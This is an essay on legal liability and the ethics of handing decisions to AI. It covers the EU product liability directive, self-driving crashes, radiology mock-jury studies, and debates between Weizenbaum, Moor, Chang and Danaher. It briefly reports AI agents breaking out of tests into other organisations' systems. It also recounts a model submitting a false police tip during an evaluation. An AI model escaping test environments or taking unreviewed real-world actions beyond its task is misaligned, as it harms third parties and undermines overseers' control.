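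### The EU's new product liability rules

A claim for a defective product doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on these claims. It covers products that go on the EU market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must put it into national law. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so a patient harmed by software that the hospital bought in 2025 may have to rely on them, unless a later update changed the software so substantially that it counts as a new product.

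The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and treats the developer as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable, even if another company built it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. A warning can't make an unsafe design acceptable, so the dosing company couldn't protect itself just by mentioning urine output in a long list of limitations. Courts must also consider foreseeable use of the product, including lapses of concentration. This matters for any system that relies on human approval, because a developer can easily foresee that nurses who approve dozens of doses a day won't read every screen carefully.

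Manufacturers that design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This largely removes Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation, because the patient doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted what the machine would do. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no scientific or technical knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for some products, and it would probably fail for the dosing software because the delay in the blood test was already well known.

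A wrong recommendation doesn't automatically prove a defect. The company could argue that its software makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, and that nobody can expect perfection. The directive doesn't specify whether courts should compare software with a person or with other software, though under the directive a better product's existence isn't enough to prove a defect. The patient would probably do better to focus on patients with sudden kidney failure than on the average error rate, and argue that the public can expect dosing software to use such a well-known warning sign or at least ask about it.

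### How the directive makes proof easier

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence in a form that people can understand, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
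- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the patient would have to explain how an AI system works internally, the patient only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

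Suppose medical experts think there is a 65% chance that the dose caused the kidney damage. In a country whose courts normally require about 90% certainty, the patient would lose an ordinary claim. Under the directive, the same evidence could be enough if the court accepts that the technical difficulties are excessive. These percentages are invented, and the directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. The company could still win by showing that the kidneys had already failed beyond recovery before the dose.

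Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy by themselves. Someone in Moffatt's position, or with a false benefit debt, would therefore need another kind of claim. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

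### The AI liability proposal that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims that depend on fault, including against organisations that use AI. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, a link the victim might otherwise be unable to prove.

The European Commission formally withdrew its AI liability proposal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). That December, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Bertuzzi, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, 2025).

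The argument resumed after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal, saying national governments had been very reluctant and it had expected no agreement soon. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating the people it harmed.

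Benifei's objection is a good one. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, asked why AI companies don't have to pay when the manufacturer of an exploding phone charger does. This comparison is less convincing, because the new product rules will treat software much like a charger when it injures someone. The rules offer much less to people who lose money because of an AI system's decision, and may not help people harmed by a system that its developer is still testing. Van Sparrentak's case for a new law covering testing and development is stronger.

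### The person in the driving seat

Road accidents show how differently the law can treat a person who is supposed to supervise a machine. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking away while a phone streamed a television show.

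The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez's inattention probably caused the crash, but also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers.

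Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no court decided whether it was liable to them. Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road, and investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That makes it hard to excuse Vasquez completely, though some people regard the driver as a moral crumple zone. It is easier to object that the only criminal conviction went to the person with the least influence over the car's design.

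In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, according to Claims Journal (2026). George McGee was using Autopilot in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. The jury set total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant.

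Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had given people too much confidence in Autopilot and let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. So the jury could blame both McGee for looking away and Tesla for a product that made this more likely. Under the EU directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, so a bystander who proved such a defect could claim all the compensation from the manufacturer instead of a third of it.

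In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, especially since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the case as pending, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add non-standard features. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total, so the appeals court could remove most of what Tesla owes while upholding the finding that it was partly responsible.

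Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. While an authorised self-driving system is in control, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives. A company answers to the regulator for that instead. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. A British law from 2018 makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that is driving itself, so victims don't have to work out what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

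This protection covers only systems that can drive safely without anyone watching, so it would probably not have helped Vasquez or McGee, who were both supposed to watch the road throughout. That limit seems right, since the protection stops a company from selling a car that drives itself and then blaming the passenger for not supervising it. But much depends on the handover, because a person who has been reading for an hour may need longer to understand the traffic than the system allows. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

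### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may look worse in court than a doctor who never used one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and each participant read one of five versions of the case. In the first, the radiologist had used no AI. In the second, an AI had also missed the problem, and in the third, an AI had found it. The other two repeated the second and third but added the AI's error rate.

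*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software, reports that 72.9% of mock jurors judged against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. The figure was 56.3% when there was no AI and 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disagreeing with the AI clearly made the radiologist look worse, but agreeing with it did not clearly help.

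AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors the AI's error rate made them less severe. This is reasonable, because if nine out of ten of an AI's alarms are false, ignoring one is much weaker evidence of carelessness.

Results like these put pressure on doctors to follow the machine. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are normal, and five of them do show a bleed. If the radiologist dismisses all 100 alarms, five patients may sue, and each can point out that the AI was right. If the radiologist orders another scan for everyone, 95 people have an unnecessary scan, but they are much less likely to sue. Following the AI therefore lowers the radiologist's legal risk, whether or not it is better for the patients.

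Following the machine may well be better for patients with suspected brain bleeds too, because finding five bleeds is worth an extra scan. The pressure to follow it is more harmful when that means an operation or a large dose of a toxic drug. A hospital that keeps a radiologist partly to reject false alarms also gains little if this pressure makes the radiologist afraid to reject them.

A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. The 282 participants all read about the same missed brain bleed, which caused irreversible damage. Nearly 75% judged against the radiologist who had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% for the one who had looked twice. Participants may have taken the second look as a sign of care, but the experiment didn't test this.

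Hospitals might respond by requiring two readings. This could improve diagnosis if radiologists do the first one before seeing the AI's answer. But if the second reading is mainly meant to impress a jury, it takes time away from other patients and does little to improve diagnosis.

Both experiments used written cases, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial. The radiologist was also wrong in every version, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by following a mistaken AI. If jurors were just as severe in that case, the legal pressure on doctors would be more balanced. Still, Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the second experiment, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such findings to decide how doctors should work with AI or whether to settle a claim.

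### A false tip to the police

Radiologists and drivers have a chance to overrule the machine, but on 18 July 2026 an AI model acted without anyone reviewing what it was about to send. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

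The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police department said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the department complained about the delay.

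Air Canada had in effect treated its chatbot as responsible for itself, but Anthropic did not try to do this with the model. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company listed the wrongful submission of a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action, and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Neither Anthropic's report nor the police statement establishes that anyone was legally liable.

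The tip had little impact partly because it happened to land in the spam folder. If detectives had followed it up and questioned an innocent person, that person might have wanted compensation. A negligence claim would probably have depended on how Anthropic set up the test, why nothing stopped the model from submitting real forms, and how soon anyone could have noticed. Anthropic would have held most of the evidence, and for 81 days the person would have had no way of knowing that the tip came from a machine.

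## Which decisions should be left to people

Liability laws determine who pays when a machine's choice goes wrong. Some people think nobody should leave certain choices to a machine, even one that rarely makes mistakes.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. The program only matched patterns in the text. David Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that people still quickly became emotionally involved with it, which startled Weizenbaum.

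In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought the limits on their use were ethical, not technical. He concluded that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

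The AI pioneer John McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and saw no objection to a computer acting as a psychotherapist if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because it would not learn about the world by living a human life. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, while harming the patient. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he could not see how that would count as a cure.

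Part of this objection is a testable prediction. Researchers could ask patients treated by software, patients who saw a therapist and patients still on a waiting list how they see themselves. If the software's patients recovered and felt no more like objects than the others did, the objection would be much weaker. Some of it would remain, because Weizenbaum also worried about how machine therapy would change a whole culture's idea of what a person is, which is much harder to measure.

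### Moor's reply

Moor thought that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat a village's illnesses better than anyone who lives there. Similarly, a computer that never has an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. The "bases" of a computer's decision could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons it offers, and Moor argued that Weizenbaum hadn't shown that people must always reject either. A computer might one day justify a court decision with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

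For Moor, a computer's competence is an empirical question, to be judged by its record and its reasons. In 1979 nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision. Moor was equally critical of people who trusted computers too easily, and thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until somebody had rigorously tested the computer.

Moor seems right that Weizenbaum gave no good argument that a computer's reasons must always be unacceptable. But competence was only part of what worried Weizenbaum. Suppose a judge and a program would give a defendant the same sentence for the same written reasons. The judge would still have to listen to the defendant and answer for the sentence, while the program wouldn't. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which leaves people with no basis for challenging it. A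 right of appeal to a human judge would solve much of this problem. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks only another person should ever send them to prison, whereas a patient with meningitis mostly wants the right drug.

### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor then considered three rules for limiting what even a competent computer may decide. Each sounds sensible, and Moor found a counterexample to each.

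The rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make fits some cases better than others. A computer that decided which shoe you put on first every morning would make your life worse, however well it chose. But doctors might want to keep making certain medical decisions, and if a computer would save many more lives, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide. This counterexample is strongest when the person who wants to decide isn't the one who will live with the result. A doctor's enjoyment of diagnosis matters little compared with a patient's life, but a patient who wants to choose their own treatment has a much stronger claim, even if they choose worse than the computer would.

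Computers should sometimes make decisions even when people would decide better, because some work is so boring, slow or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a few more mistakes. Moor's examples were certain factory jobs and long space flights.

Requiring that people always be able to override computers' decisions could cause more harm than it prevents. Moor imagined that computers drive cars much more safely than people do, and that accidents rise sharply when passengers take over. If passengers' overrides prevented 20 crashes a year but caused 60, removing the override would mean 40 fewer crashes a year overall, although it would also allow 20 that passengers could have prevented. The lock that stops pilots from using reverse thrust in the air already applies this idea. But Moor's example only supports taking away a passenger's control over a particular journey. The government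 would still need to be able to take the cars off the road if a software update made them dangerous.

### Moor's own limit

Moor preferred to judge each use of a computer by whether the computer serves our goals better than a person would, but held that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. Moor's examples of basic values were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. We use these values to judge all our other decisions, so if a computer changed them, we would have no deeper standard for checking the change. The computer might, for example, start to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

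Moor expected this limit to keep very few decisions from computers, because people rarely change their basic goals. That may be true of the goals, but leaving "the priorities among them" to people as well could exclude many decisions. For example, almost everyone wants a health service both to save lives and to treat different regions fairly, but whoever allocates organs has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

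*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) takes an example from research on allocating donor livers in the United States. One possible rule scores each patient by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital, and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. A long journey leaves the liver without a blood supply for longer, but ignoring distant patients makes people's chances depend on where they live. The table applies this kind of rule to two invented patients.

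| | Urgency | Distance | Score with a penalty of 0.5 per 100 km | Score with a penalty of 1 per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 35 | 800 km | 31 | 27 |
| Patient B | 30 | 100 km | 29.5 | 29 |

A gets the liver with the smaller penalty, and B gets it with the larger one. The order switches at a penalty of about 0.71. If a public body chose the penalty, the computer that ranks A and B is only doing arithmetic and doesn't cross Moor's limit, but it would if it chose the penalty itself.

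Some cases are harder to classify. Software might learn the penalty from thousands of past decisions by surgeons, none of whom thought about the trade-off in those terms. Similarly, as Wang describes, a self-driving car's software typically picks a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and other goals. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, and no one claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear which risks. This satisfies Moor's rule, because no computer has set the priorities, but no person has deliberately set them either. A better rule would require that an identifiable person or body chose the priorities and knew what effects they would have.

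### Choices with no best option

Some philosophers think there is often no correct way to rank competing values. If there always were one, a computer might eventually become better than people at finding it.

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) imagines someone choosing between a secure job as an accountant and a more satisfying but less secure life as a musician. Neither seems better overall. If they were equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should settle the matter, but many people would be just as torn. So the two jobs don't seem equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options *on a par*.

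People might instead hesitate because they don't know which option is better. Someone holding two heavy boxes may be unable to tell which weighs more, even after a gram is added to one of them, although one box certainly is heavier. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, answers with an example of Chang's. Someone who has tasted both the apple pie and the lemon sorbet knows exactly how each one tastes to them, but may find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream to the pie may not decide it, even though they prefer pie with cream. This is a fair answer about desserts but a less convincing one about careers, because people are often wrong about what will suit them.

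Philosophers still disagree about whether things can be incomparable in value. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that if two things can each be compared with themselves in some respect, one is at least as good as the other in that respect. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects some of their arguments.

Goodman concludes that there are choices AI can't resolve. Machine learning needs a goal expressed as a single number, and one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another, so it can't represent options that are on a par. This is true of software that has to give every option one score, but software can also work with a range of values. In the gentamicin example, 320 mg scored higher if kidney damage counted half as much as a cure, and 240 mg scored higher if the two counted equally. Suppose the hospital will say only that the right weight for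 kidney damage lies between those two. A program could then recommend a dose only if it scores higher across the whole range, which neither dose does.

If the chance of a cure with 320 mg rises from 90% to 90.5%, that dose scores 85.5 against 84 at one end of the range and 80.5 against 82 at the other, so neither dose scores higher throughout. The program therefore doesn't rank either dose as better or treat the two as equal, just as a torn person wouldn't. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) similarly argue that algorithms can compare unlike things if their rankings allow for parity. The program can't determine whether the hospital gave a range because it is unsure of the right weight or because there is no right weight.

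A simpler method, which lists every option unless another is better on all counts, would keep far too many options. Wang points out that it would list a piece of cake alongside preventing the Holocaust, because the cake does better on at least one count.

### Choosing as a commitment

According to Chang, when the reasons for each option don't settle a choice, people can create new reasons by committing to one option. Someone who decides to be a musician becomes a person who puts art before security, and that commitment then gives them a reason to stick with music. People can also drift into an option without committing to it.

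Chang therefore thinks, in *Human in the Loop!*, that how such options compare never makes it acceptable to choose between them by flipping a coin. Wang accepts that a coin is unsuitable for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother, but sees nothing wrong with using one to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. The disagreement may be small, because Chang's view allows flipping a coin for other reasons, such as saving time.

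If Chang is right, someone who lets an app choose their career loses something even if the app chooses well. Kozlovski thinks that people who delegate such choices give up the power to shape who they are. This probably overstates the harm of delegating a single choice. Someone who goes into music because an app chose it may come to love it and commit to it later, as people do with jobs they first took by accident. A person who let software make every choice of this kind would lose much more.

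It also matters whose life the choice will shape. A patient deciding between surgery and a few good weeks at home is deciding what to care about most, and a machine that chose for them would take that decision away. But a doctor choosing which of two strangers gets a ventilator isn't shaping their own life in the same way, and the patients could reasonably object if their survival depended on what kind of person the doctor decided to be that night. In such cases the public should make the commitment. Kozlovski asks, for example, whether a society should put the worst off first or those who would benefit most, and Goodman argues that people have to commit to a definition of fairness before anyone can build it into software. So the argument gives people a strong reason to make personal choices themselves and to set public priorities, but only a weak reason to have a person choose each patient.

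Chang suggests building machines that recognise hard choices and pass them to a person. This would suit a career app. Wang doubts that human involvement is enough in many settings, and a car that picks a new path many times a second can't ask a person each time. Building a machine that makes its own commitments isn't easy either. Wang thinks it would need to be able to change its own objectives, which Moor wanted to forbid.

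### Danaher's case for giving tragic choices away

Danaher draws almost the opposite lesson from the same kind of difficulty. He argues from three premises that some choices are worth handing over to a computer *because* they have no good answer.

Danaher's first point is that many moral choices are tragic, meaning that whatever one chooses, some duty is left unmet. Suppose a doctor can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. One could object that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, or that the doctor should simply save whoever stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher replies with the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who believes they got married on a Friday drops that belief on learning it was a Saturday, but someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York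 may still want New York. Williams thought that the duty to the patient who wasn't saved likewise remains in some form. The philosopher Lisa Tessman offers a deeper explanation: values don't all reduce to one scale, and each person is unique, so saving one patient can't make up for what the doctor owed the other.

Lingering regret is fairly weak evidence that anyone did wrong, since people also feel guilty about accidents they couldn't have prevented. Danaher's fallback is that it may be enough for choices to *seem* tragic, because people still suffer from making them. This makes the premise much easier to accept but the argument more modest, because the machine may only be sparing people distress.

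Danaher's second premise is that people cope with tragic choices by denial, delegation or taking responsibility, and that all three have drawbacks. Denial lets people feel good about themselves and carry on, but they have to ignore the truth. Delegation can bring in somebody impartial, such as an arbitrator for two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly. But it may concentrate the distress on a few people, such as the moderators who review traumatic posts for Facebook, and people who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral choices. Taking responsibility develops that ability, but other people may unfairly blame the decision-maker for a choice that had no right answer.

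The third premise is that today's machines can make such choices without suffering over them, so delegating to a machine avoids one of the main drawbacks of delegating to a person. However, people only get this benefit if they accept a responsibility gap. If everyone still holds the doctor responsible for the outcome, the doctor is no better off. Danaher therefore concludes that some responsibility gaps are good.

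Danaher defends letting computers make the choice only for tragic choices, and only when people have good reason to think that the machine is reliable and takes the moral trade-offs into account. People should also keep enough hard choices to stay in practice at making them.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof, in a sympathetic review for Jotwell (2022), extends the point about moderators to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage. If software did these jobs equally well, it would spare them a lot of painful material. This is a good reason to use software, but using it doesn't require a responsibility gap. A social media company could let software watch the videos and still answer for every post the company removed. Crootof still expects to argue for closing such gaps, but with more nuance than before.

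### Would a lottery do just as well?

Difficult decisions can also be made by rolling a die, which, like a computer, can't suffer from making them. Danaher discusses work by Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky on the use of lotteries in law, and the old example of three sailors on a raft that can carry only two. Drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and doesn't require anyone to judge whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, and adds that computers are useful for running large ones. But when a health service divides its budget among hospitals, the options are rarely so evenly balanced, and people want them to be weighed.

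Using a lottery to allocate a ventilator can lead to more deaths. Suppose two patients each have a 10% chance of surviving without the only ventilator. With it, one would have an 80% chance and the other a 50% chance. Giving it to the first adds 0.7 expected survivors, and giving it to the second adds 0.4. A fair coin adds 0.55 on average, so over 100 such pairs it would lead to about 15 more deaths than always choosing the first patient. A lottery weighted by benefit, with odds of 7 to 4, would reduce the extra deaths to about 11. If the second patient's chance were 79%, the coin would lead to only about half an extra death per 100 pairs, and many people would think that acceptable for the sake of treating both patients equally. So Danaher's reply is right when the options differ a lot, but when they are close, a coin is good enough and much easier to check than software.

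### Does the delegator keep all the responsibility?

As Danaher presents it, Ezio Di Nucci's objection uses the example of hospital managers who let a machine divide money between treatments. If they had divided the money themselves, they would be responsible for the result. Di Nucci sees no reason why handing the job to a machine should change that, since the managers chose to make the decision this way.

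Danaher accepts that people are responsible for choosing to delegate, but gives three reasons to think they can be less responsible for what follows. First, the decision to delegate is somewhat separate from the decision that results, and the farmers may be right to use an arbitrator whatever the arbitrator decides. Second, people who understand how tragic such choices are should be slower to blame anyone for delegating them. Third, perhaps nobody should have been held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place, in which case delegation hasn't removed any responsibility that ought to exist.

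The comparison with the arbitrator is weaker than it looks, because people can ask an arbitrator to explain the decision. As for the last reply, if it is unfair to blame a doctor for choosing between two patients, we could stop blaming the doctor without handing the choice to a machine. Danaher thinks our habits of blame are too strong for that and hopes machines might disrupt them. They might, but the loan experiments suggested that people who work beside machines sometimes attract more blame.

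Even so, Danaher has a good case against Di Nucci on blame. But as with the wrong dose, patients can ask for an explanation even when nobody is to blame, and the managers would have no excuse for refusing to give one.

### Could anyone call a choice tragic to escape blame?

Agency laundering is a more practical worry. Danaher first replies that if people shouldn't be held responsible for tragic choices, those who delegate them aren't escaping any responsibility they ought to bear. But Danaher admits that some people will falsely describe a choice as tragic, and wants open discussion of whether it is before anyone delegates it. If a delegated choice does unexpected harm, public insurance funds could compensate the victims without anyone being found at fault.

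These safeguards are sensible, but somebody independent needs to apply them. An insurer that refuses to pay for nursing care might say it faces a tragic conflict between patients, when the real conflict is between patients and its profits. Officials could have described Robodebt as a painful balance between claimants and taxpayers, although the debts had no legal basis and stopping the scheme was not a tragic choice.

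### Do formulas make the tragedy harder to ignore?

The last objection is that machines may increase the burden of tragic choices by making the trade-offs explicit. Danaher's example is COMPAS, a program that some US states used to estimate whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than white people. The debate that followed drew attention to a mathematical conflict between different ideas of fairness. A made-up example with 1,000 people in each group can show this conflict.

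| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 100 |
| Of these, how many reoffend | 375 (75%) | 75 (75%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 900 |
| Of these, how many reoffend | 125 (25%) | 225 (25%) |
| Total who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, how many were rated high risk | 125 (25%) | 25 (3.6%) |

The ratings are fair in one way, because "high risk" means a 75% chance of reoffending in both groups. But among people who won't reoffend, those in group A are seven times as likely to be rated high risk as those in group B. This happens because half of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B. Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that these kinds of fairness conditions generally can't all be met at once. A judge working by instinct faces the same conflict but may never notice it, whereas the software's designer has to settle it.

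Danaher concedes that software can have this effect and that some people will welcome it. But designers can also build systems that weigh many considerations without revealing how. Danaher thinks this opacity may sometimes be an advantage, because it spares people from confronting the trade-off.

This is the least convincing of the replies. Danaher also wants people to delegate only to machines they know to be reliable and sensitive to the trade-offs. To know that, somebody has to measure how the system treats different groups, as in the table, which makes the trade-off visible again. Opacity would mainly hide it from the people it disadvantages, who have the most reason to want to see it.

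### Who sets the rule and who applies it

Deciding who gets a liver involves choosing a rule and then applying it to particular patients. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) calls the first an *original* decision and the second a *derivative* one. For example, a nurse in an emergency department follows the hospital's guidelines and gives a young woman with chest pain low priority, because women her age rarely have heart trouble. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh holds the people who wrote them responsible, not the nurse. A computer could do the nurse's sorting, but only people should write the guidelines, because a computer can't be held responsible for them.

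Computers can still help people write the rule. In the liver research that Wang describes, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used past US data to simulate hundreds of versions of seven allocation schemes. For each version, they recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance livers travelled and how sick the recipients were. Suppose four of the versions gave these results (the numbers are invented).

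| Version | Deaths per year | Gap in access between regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 2 | 1,010 | 12 points |
| 3 | 1,040 | 5 points |
| 4 | 1,045 | 14 points |

The computer can safely reject version 4, because versions 2 and 3 are better in both columns. It can also show that moving from version 1 to version 2 narrows the gap by 8 points but adds 10 deaths a year, while moving from version 2 to version 3 narrows it by another 7 points but adds another 30 deaths a year. It can't determine whether either step is worth taking, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers.

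The two kinds of decision are often hard to separate, as Alrawashdeh accepts, and people can set a priority without realising it. For example, a formula might give each liver to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it, but count only the first five years after the transplant. Its designers might have a good statistical reason, such as having reliable survival data for only five years. The table shows how this limit could affect a younger patient.

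| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, without and with a transplant | 2.5 and 4.8 | 1 and 4.5 |
| Gain that the formula counts | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| Total years left, without and with a transplant | 4 and 35 | 1 and 15 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 31 years | 14 years |

The formula puts the 60-year-old first, while one that counted whole lifetimes would put the 30-year-old first. Either order is defensible, because the older patient will die sooner without a liver and the younger one has far more to gain. But choosing between them sets the kind of priority that Moor wanted people to set, and a health service could easily treat it as a technical detail. Before adopting such a formula, the service should publish how it would rank patients of different ages, then check after a year whether it worked as expected.

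Decisions about ventilators in a pandemic are different because there may be no time for any of this. A doctor who has to choose within minutes, with both patients in view, is also the person Danaher most wants to help. A rule agreed in advance would do much of what Danaher wants. Even if it were printed on a card, it would spare the doctor the choice, and the body that adopted it could explain and defend it, so relieving the doctor doesn't have to leave a responsibility gap. But a rule written before a new disease appears may rest on poor predictions. It also has to cover whether to take a ventilator away from a patient who isn't improving and give it to someone else, a question that doesn't arise with livers.

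Doctors will sometimes know that a rule is about to give the wrong result. They should be able to stop it when it relies on incorrect information, such as an outdated test result or the wrong age. Letting them change how much age or urgency counts for a particular patient is riskier, because it gives them back the burden the rule was meant to lift and makes a patient's chances depend on who is on duty.
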